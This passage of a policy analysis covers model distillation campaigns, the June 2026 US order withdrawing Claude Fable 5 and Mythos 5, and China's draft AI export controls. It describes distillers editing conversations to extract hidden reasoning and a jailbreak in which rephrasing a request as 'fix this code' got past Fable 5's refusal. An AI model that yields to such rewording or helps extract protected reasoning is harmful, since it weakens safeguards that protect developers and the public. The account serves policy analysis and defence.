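The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate. They also want developers to share information about suspicious activity with each other, since a distiller can spread its requests over several providers. Developers have been slow to do this, partly because they fear that sharing such information with competitors could break antitrust law. The agencies' most contentious advice is to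 subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### Disrupting the campaigns

In October, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The company had limited customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had used to get at hidden reasoning. It had also deployed classifiers to block attempts to extract that reasoning and begun charging for blocked requests. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

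These figures cover only the harvesting that Anthropic can detect, and most concern reasoning rather than ordinary answers. A distiller that gave up on Claude could turn to a less protected model, so Anthropic urged other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences.

The defences also cost money, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic said it had turned away meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. It said the classifiers' false-positive rate was below 0.1 percent, but on a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day, they could still block up to 100,000 of them.

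Some evidence suggests that the measures have hurt. Z.AI planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed part of the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and said a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and the new restrictions on rented chips threatened to delay GLM-5.5 further. But if the source is right, Z.AI had been relying on distillation and American developers interfered with it.

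### How much distillation contributes

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

Lambert tried to estimate the effect of distillation from Anthropic's February figures. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to train the open model Olmo 3. A set ten times larger could meaningfully improve a model, but Lambert thought DeepSeek's share would have had a negligible effect and doubted that distillation was crucial for any of the three companies. The table uses the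 same range of tokens per exchange for each company's campaign, including Alibaba's, which Anthropic disclosed months after Lambert's analysis.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with Olmo 3's example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Less than a fifth |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 2 to 4 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 7 to 16 times |
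| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | 76 to 189 times |

Alibaba's total weakens the argument that the quantities are too small to matter. But quantity is a crude measure, because many exchanges may be useless for training, and Lambert notes that answers from a stronger teacher model sometimes make a student model worse.

The sceptics' better argument is that distillation is little help in the stage of training that brings the largest gains. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says that developers mostly use other models' answers to give their own model a start on difficult problems. Those gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful methods more likely. The essay explains that this works best on the model's own attempts,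 so another model's answers are little help. DeepSeek showed that the head start was not essential when it trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, although the result was less polished. If American developers cut off all access, Chinese companies could pay human experts to write examples, as American companies do, but this would cost more.

Zyphra's essay is not neutral, because the company also trains on other models' answers. Anthropic is not neutral either, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls. It argues that those companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. According to Just Security, the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company. The House bill would require the government to investigate this.

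It is hard to tell how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. The September advisory says that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect because the timing was too tight. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, which left less than seven weeks to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Both accounts could be partly right if Moonshot gathered the data but had time for only a late round of training.

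### The lag behind closed models

If distillation let rivals copy the best closed models quickly and fully, the rivals' models would be close behind. Published estimates of the lag vary. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best rival model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity. On its broader index of ability, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026.

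The choice of tests explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. A model may also lag further in a specialised field such as cybersecurity than its average score suggests.

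None of these figures measures distillation. A developer can fall behind because it has fewer chips or less experienced staff, or because it waits to copy others' discoveries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Chips aren't the whole explanation, since Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, and Amazon can buy as many American chips as it can afford.

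A better test would be whether the lag grows now that Anthropic has tightened its defences. By early December 2026, too little time had passed to tell, and the November chip rule will make the result harder to interpret. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would set some companies back temporarily and hurt independent ones more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

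### Does distillation make a weight control pointless?

Guarding a model's weights still matters when rivals can distill its answers, because the weights are much more useful. Someone who steals them has the whole model at once and can read its full output probabilities, which allow the more powerful method of training a student model that Hinton and colleagues used. A distiller gets only sampled text, increasingly without the reasoning behind it, and can't query a model that the developer hasn't released. As far as anyone knows, Chinese developers have not had stolen weights, and estimates from Raschka and Epoch AI still put their best models three to seven months behind US models. A control that prevents theft helps preserve that lead.

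A partial copy may still be dangerous. Anthropic says that Z.AI (also called Zhipu) distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.AI's GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. This doesn't prove that the ability came from distillation, but a government worried about one particular skill has little reason to be reassured by the model's weaknesses in other areas.

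Distillation also gives the developer more chances to intervene than stealing the weights does. A thief may need to transfer the weights only once, while a distiller has to keep sending requests to the developer's servers for weeks or months. Anthropic detected several distillation campaigns, linked them to companies and disrupted at least some.

Punishment has been much less effective. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet according to the September advisory, the company had distilled billions of tokens by mid-2026. The listing applies only to exports, which have traditionally not included hosted access. Prosecutors could try charges of trade-secret theft or unauthorised computer access, but the law is unsettled on whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, and American courts could rarely reach defendants in China.

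This gap in the law concerns outputs, so a company that distils Claude does not break a control on Claude's weights. Distillation is therefore no evidence that officials would fail to prevent or detect a transfer of weights, but it does affect how useful the control is. If distillation shortened the lag behind US models to a few weeks, even perfect enforcement would protect very little. To prevent that, the government would have to restrict who may use the models, and developers would have to verify their customers' identities.

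## The June 2026 order against two Claude models

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found that it could not check its customers' nationality, and within hours it had withdrawn both models from everyone, Americans included. The order lasted 18 days. Because BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, it was the first American export control on an AI model that a company had to obey.

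### What the letter required

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was the version for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

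Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Its main requirement was that Anthropic apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's account, reposted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

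The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company. According to S&P Global (2026), Under Secretary Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 export law lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain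 countries, including China and Russia.

Neither provision requires the item to be on a control list, so Lutnick did not need to rely on ECCN 4E091, the diffusion rule's classification for weights. That rule would not have restricted hosted access anyway.

The military-intelligence provision is an odd basis for a worldwide restriction. It concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to a programmer in Canada. Mayer Brown calls its use against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, unprecedented. The government could answer that a hostile service can hide behind a customer in a friendly country, which is how BIS justified the diffusion rule's worldwide licence. But Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

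Members of Congress from both parties also questioned the procedure. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four of them asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice they believed the 2018 law requires before officials control an emerging technology. Kessler later said the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

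### The disputed flaw in Fable 5

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The government and Anthropic disagree about what the jailbreak made possible and how Anthropic responded.

Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness" and reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a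 phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same.

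Anthropic also showed the research paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert. As CEPA (2026) describes the experiment, the researchers took code with known vulnerabilities, added code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they told it to "fix this code". Moussouris concluded that the export controls were harming American cybersecurity, because defenders need this kind of help.

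The two sides also disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter arrived. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that in their first call, officials gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything.

Public evidence can't establish what was said on the phone. On the technical question, Anthropic has made the more detailed case, and outsiders can test the models it named, while the government has not published its evaluation. However, Anthropic ran its own tests and chose its own expert, and a finding about Amazon's report would not rule out a more serious workaround found by someone else. If Anthropic is right, the order protected very little, because a licence requirement does little to restrict an ability that foreigners can get from other models.

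### Sorting users by nationality

Conditions for quick compliance were nearly ideal. One company controlled access to both models, and no ordinary customer had a copy of the weights. The company was also preparing to go public, so it had much to lose from a prosecution. Compliance was easy to check because anyone with an account could see that the models were gone. But open compliance with an order does not show whether the government could stop a secret transfer of weights.

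The order was much harder to apply only to those it covered. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A user's internet address shows roughly where they are, but not their citizenship. Blocking foreign addresses would have cut off Americans travelling abroad while letting in a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

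Checking passports would have taken time and still let some foreign users through. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign and an identity check wrongly passed one in a thousand, 100,000 people would have had access without a licence.

Business accounts also make enforcement difficult because they identify a company, not the person typing. For example, The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some developers at Legion, an American legal software company, are Canadians working in Canada. Anthropic's customers may also build Claude into their own products, whose users Anthropic never deals with.

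Developers could prepare for another such order by setting up a way to check users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig says AI developers and their customers should evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept serving many Americans, but it would have had to demand identity documents from people who only wanted help with their code.

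The shutdown also affected people whose cooperation the government had reason to want. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. Rozenshtein warned that barring Anthropic's foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect when they argue that such a ban locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models. They reason that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, but many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

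### How the government lifted the order

Lutnick began to relax the order after two weeks. On 26 June he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

A list of approved customers made selective access possible because Anthropic could check a customer's name against it without asking about each employee's nationality. This suited Mythos 5, which had only a few vetted customers. It would have been unworkable for Fable 5 unless officials were willing to approve millions of customers.

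On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A small group of trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
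| From 1 July | The general public | Trusted partners, with talks continuing about a wider group |

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

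The government therefore got more cooperation than any export rule requires. It is hard to say how much of this the order produced, because Anthropic said its promises partly reflected existing work with the government, which had tested Fable 5 before its release.

### Is hosted access an export?

A court could have blocked enforcement of the order, and there were good grounds for asking it to. The main requirement in Lutnick's letter covers exporting and transferring the models but does not mention using them over the internet. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have kept its foreign customers and only barred foreign employees from handling the weights. But Lutnick evidently meant to control use as well, since his letter of 26 June, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, allowed trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5.

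That conflicts with BIS's own advisory opinions on remote access. Mayer Brown points out that these were still on the BIS website. The law firm adds that Congress would have little need for the pending Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had this power.

The law treats foreigners in the United States differently from users abroad. For a foreigner in the country, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review applies this to a Fable 5 user, who sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. For a user abroad, who also receives only an answer, the government would have to argue that the model itself had left the country.

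The Commerce Department's own rules weaken one argument it might make, that access to a model amounts to a release because users can extract some of the model's abilities through distillation. The rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. It would be strange to treat a model's answers as a release because they make laborious copying possible when the same possibility doesn't count for ordinary software.

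A more promising theory for the government is that some answers are themselves exports. Rozenshtein notes that controlled "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and those items could include tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might then need a licence. But most answers have nothing to do with weapons, and the order covered the models as a whole. To defend the order on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which again depends on the disputed jailbreak.

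Legion sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 law. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion dropped it once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful, so BIS can issue a similar order and the next company can raise the same objections.

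Anthropic obeyed the June order first and negotiated afterwards, so legal doubts did not delay compliance. It was willing to go to court, and was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply-chain risk. A company that expected a long shutdown might instead ask a judge for an emergency ruling. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a general control with technical criteria under 0Y521, a temporary classification for newly controlled items. That would make it clearer which models need a licence, but it would not settle whether using a model counts as exporting it.

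### Did the order drive users to foreign models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing on 1 July, argue that denying models to foreigners teaches them to avoid American suppliers and does not keep the United States ahead. They present three foreign releases as responses to the order and write that "None of this was coincidence". The dates support this claim for the advertising of two of the releases, but work on all three began before the order.

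The Chinese company Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, but only to paying subscribers of its coding service. Willison (2026) reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the company published the weights under a permissive licence on 16 June. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Saturday morning, Beijing time, so Z.ai had less than a day to respond. That was long enough to change its launch plans but not to train a model with 753 billion parameters.

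Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* describes the Saturday launch as unusual and suggests that Z.ai was exploiting a controversy separate from the order, over safeguards that Anthropic had silently applied to AI researchers. The order had probably influenced the advertising by the time the weights came out. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, promises "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

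In the second release, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Rio de Janeiro City Hall (2026) had presented the Rio 3 Open family of six free models on 2 April, ten weeks before the order. The project was therefore not a response to Lutnick, though officials may have chosen the June date to make a point.

The Japanese company Sakana AI did mention the order in its advertising. *Sakana Fugu*, its launch announcement, advertises leading performance "without the risk of export controls". But nearly 500 people had already tried Fugu in a test programme. Fugu also depends on American companies, because it passes work to other developers' models, including Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini. It could switch to another supplier if one model became unavailable, but an order covering several American developers would remove much of what it sells.

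There is little direct evidence that customers switched because of the order. GLM-5.2 topped the rankings of openly available models within a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. But rankings mostly reflect quality, and Interconnects reported that researchers praised the model after using it for real work. The growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter, which Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite, began in late 2024, so an 18-day order in 2026 can't explain most of it. Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout, so a customer who lost Fable 5 could return to Opus 4.8.

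Graylin and Rosenwasser are more convincing about trust. A government choosing a supplier for its hospitals or power grid plans years ahead and will care that it could suddenly lose access to a model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, as warning that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". It also notes that a presidential memorandum in early June demanded that no company be able to disable AI systems that American forces depend on. A week later, the administration made Anthropic cut off allied governments. Any loss of business from this would appear over several years, as contracts come up for renewal.

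### Export controls as pressure on companies

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, takes a more favourable view of export controls. In October 2026, he told The Information that they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). As evidence, he said that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. He also cited the old limits on encryption exports, which constrained American companies, though they did not stop PGP.

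Anthropic's behaviour supports Michael, since the company complied the same day and then offered the government more cooperation. Other companies may have learned from its experience. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, although apparently no licence requirement applied. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary review process that President Trump had set up earlier in June. But that process may also have influenced OpenAI, so its caution can't be attributed to the Anthropic order alone.

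Using export controls to discipline companies carries a legal risk. A company fighting a future order could quote Michael's remarks to argue that the government wanted obedience and used the danger of a foreign military getting the model as a pretext.

Michael and his critics are mostly talking about different things. The government showed in June that it could make an American developer withdraw a model, and foreign customers could not use Fable 5 for 18 days. They could still use Kimi or GLM, though, and a letter from BIS would not make Z.ai withdraw GLM-5.2.

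## China's October 2026 draft controls

The Chinese government has much more power over Z.ai than BIS does, and it has proposed export controls that could cover the company's future models. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It contains a draft list of technologies to control and a requirement to register exports. The registration requirement took effect the same day.

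### The draft list and the registration duty

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. Companies cannot export prohibited technologies and need a licence for restricted ones, as China Daily explained after an earlier revision. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the draft's licence requirements will bind companies only once a final catalogue takes effect.

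Until then, a company must register with the commerce ministry before exporting a listed technology, stating who will receive it, in which country, for what use and at what price. This duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. The announcement does not require companies to wait for approval after registering, and it lists no penalty for failing to register.

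The duty covers more than sending files. A trade lawyer in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) said it could affect cross-border investments, intellectual-property deals and company sales. Lawyers and bankers have to document such deals, so the ministry is more likely to learn of them than of an upload.

Two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, registered within days and went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). 玉渊谭天 is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, and it was defending the policy. Even if its report is accurate, registration by two prominent companies is weak evidence of enforcement, though it does suggest that registering need not delay a release for long.

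### What counts as an export

A ministry spokesperson, quoted in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), said the main question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The draft therefore does not cover hosted access, and neither did the American diffusion rule. The table shows how the draft would treat a model in the restricted category.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
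|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Not an export of the model |
| In a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| On other machines abroad, such as a customer's servers | Export, generally needing an ordinary licence |
| As newly published open weights | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
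| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The rules are much easier to enforce because they leave out hosted access. Chinese developers don't have to work out each user's nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June. The ministry can concentrate on the few occasions when a company hands over a copy of a model's weights.

The boundary for "lightweight" versions is less clear because the spokesperson did not define the term. Anyone who runs such a version has its weights. A company could call a quantized model lightweight even if it kept most of the original's abilities, and officials would have to test the model to dispute the label.

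Models trained abroad are another difficulty. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia and trains a model there, the finished weights may never have been in China to export. Officials could still argue that the company exported technology, since its methods and staff may have come from China. But that would be harder to prove than sending a file from Beijing, and the draft offers automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources. American officials tried to solve the same problem in 2025 by claiming jurisdiction over weights trained on American chips.

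### Three tests for a restricted model

The draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. According to the magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but qualifies by ranking in the top ten.

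For the registration duty, exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. 玉渊谭天 argues that numerical thresholds save companies from guessing what officials want, but this is true only if companies and officials can arrive at the same number.

The parameter test is the easiest to check. Anyone with the file can count the parameters, and quantizing the model does not change the count. A developer could stay below the threshold by designing a smaller model or by removing weights after training. Cutting 5 percent of the weights from a 2.1-trillion-parameter model would bring it just under 2 trillion, probably with little effect on what it can do. The test would still be useful against a company that had not planned ahead.

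Training compute is harder to verify, since an official needs the developer's records. Chinese officials can more easily demand these from a company in Beijing than from a foreign data centre where it rented chips. The compute test also misses many large models that the parameter test would include. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those add to the operation count. By the formula in the diffusion rule, a model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 8 trillion tokens. If it used 50 billion of them at a time, it would need about 330 trillion tokens, probably far more than its developer would train it on.

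The top-ten test's threshold rises automatically as models improve, and the test can catch a small, efficiently trained model that the other two miss, as it does with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But it requires an agreed ranking, and the results depend heavily on which benchmarks the ranking uses. Officials would also have to decide how to count several versions of one model. If each version took its own place, American models could fill the top ten and leave no room for a Chinese one. A model's position can also change within weeks, so a company might need a licence when it signed a contract but not when it delivered the weights.

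An unreleased model would have no public ranking, so its developer would have to test it privately. 玉渊谭天 reasonably points out that evaluating a model costs far less than training one, so government laboratories could check the developer's results. The laboratories would first need access to the model.

The draft would also prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Nobody can reliably determine from a model's weights everything it was trained on, so officials would have to inspect the company's data. An exporter that wanted to avoid the ban would have an incentive to keep poor records.

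For AI agents, 荣 lists much more detailed thresholds. One covers planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 steps, with at least 80 percent accuracy in dividing up the work and a 90 percent success rate on the individual steps. Another covers systems that can use at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one at least 90 percent of the time. An agent's success rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so unless the ministries specify a standard set of tasks, a company could stay below the thresholds by testing on harder ones.

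### Publishing the weights

The draft does little to stop foreigners from obtaining leading Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights. 荣 expects it to place no real restriction on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, because they are already in the public domain. ERNIE 5.0 is closed and gets no such exemption.

Future releases, by contrast, would qualify for automatic licences, as 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports, and the ministry promises that companies can export almost as soon as they file. But the developer of a restricted model would still have to tell the government before publishing it, and an official worried about the model could ask the company to wait.

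The ministry has considered going further. In July 2026, OODA Loop's *china weighs tighter export controls on ai models and chips* relayed a report that the ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' downloads of weights while preserving hosted access. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft is much closer to light registration. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that the ministries had adopted many of the companies' suggestions.

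China could tighten the rules later by withdrawing the automatic licences for open releases. To restrict open releases in the same way, BIS would have to end its exemption for published technology and would probably face a First Amendment challenge. A Chinese developer has no comparable prospect of getting a court to overrule the ministry, but Chinese officials would still have to act before a model's release.

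The draft rules also make it easier to publish a model's weights than to export them to a single customer, even though publishing spreads the model further. A Chinese company that wanted to install a closed model in the restricted category for one bank in Singapore would generally need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. If it published the weights for everyone, including the bank, it would get a licence automatically. The diffusion rule had a similar gap.

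This suggests that the government mainly wants to keep ownership of Chinese technology at home and supervise private deals. It makes little sense as an attempt to deny foreigners the best Chinese models. The spokesperson cited preventing misuse as a reason for the controls and openness as another aim. The draft deals with misuse more directly by prohibiting exports of AI technology for generating malicious code.

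### Manus, TikTok and the government's hold over companies

China's best recent demonstration of power over an AI company came through its review of foreign investment, not the technology catalogue. Manus developed an AI agent in China, then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Within two weeks, 荣 reports, several Chinese ministries had begun an investigation. In April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus said in August that it was independent again.

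Manus remained within the Chinese government's reach even after it moved to Singapore and found an American buyer. But the deal was public, so officials did not have to detect it. Unwinding it took about eight months, and Meta's engineers would have kept anything they had learned about the technology by then. Under the October announcement, a company in Manus' position would have to register before a foreign buyer took control, if its technology was still in China and on the list.

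The catalogue mattered more in the dispute over TikTok. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the two ministries added personalized recommendation technology to the catalogue. ByteDance said it would obey the new rules, so a buyer who wanted TikTok's algorithm would need the Chinese government's permission. In September 2025, a Chinese official said the two countries had agreed to a deal that included licensing the algorithm. A joint venture took over the American business in January 2026.

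ByteDance therefore avoided an outright sale of the algorithm through more than five years of American pressure. The catalogue gave the Chinese government a say in the deal, though the government could have pressed ByteDance in other ways. As with Manus, both sides negotiated publicly over an asset with a known owner. Neither case shows whether the ministries could detect an engineer secretly sending a model abroad or a company misreporting its training compute.

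Some evidence suggests that the ministries have managed the catalogue badly. The website Personal Learnings summarises research that describes the catalogue's management as "weak" and the system as opaque, slow and more reactive than strategic. The researchers recommend choosing which technologies to restrict by using a set of tests modelled on American practice. The October draft's numerical thresholds may make the catalogue less opaque, but they do not give officials a way to find violations.

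China's success with other export controls is not a good guide either. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, attributes the country's leverage to critical resources rather than frontier technology (RSIS, 2026). China refines about 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, and Western carmakers soon ran into trouble when it restricted exports in 2025. A foreign company that loses access to a Chinese model can usually switch to another model. Rare earths also have to pass through a port, yet the commerce ministry still seeks tips from informants. In June 2026 it expanded its system for reporting illegal exports of strategic minerals, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.

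American officials can also act quickly against a domestic company. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. Manus took months to leave Meta, but undoing a purchase is much harder than switching off a service. The Chinese government's main advantage is that its companies have little chance of resisting it in court or in public, which helps it prevent releases it knows about and punish companies that defy it.

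It helps much less against theft. If someone secretly copied the weights of a closed model such as ERNIE 5.0, the commerce ministry, like BIS, would depend on the company's logs and its willingness to report what they contained.
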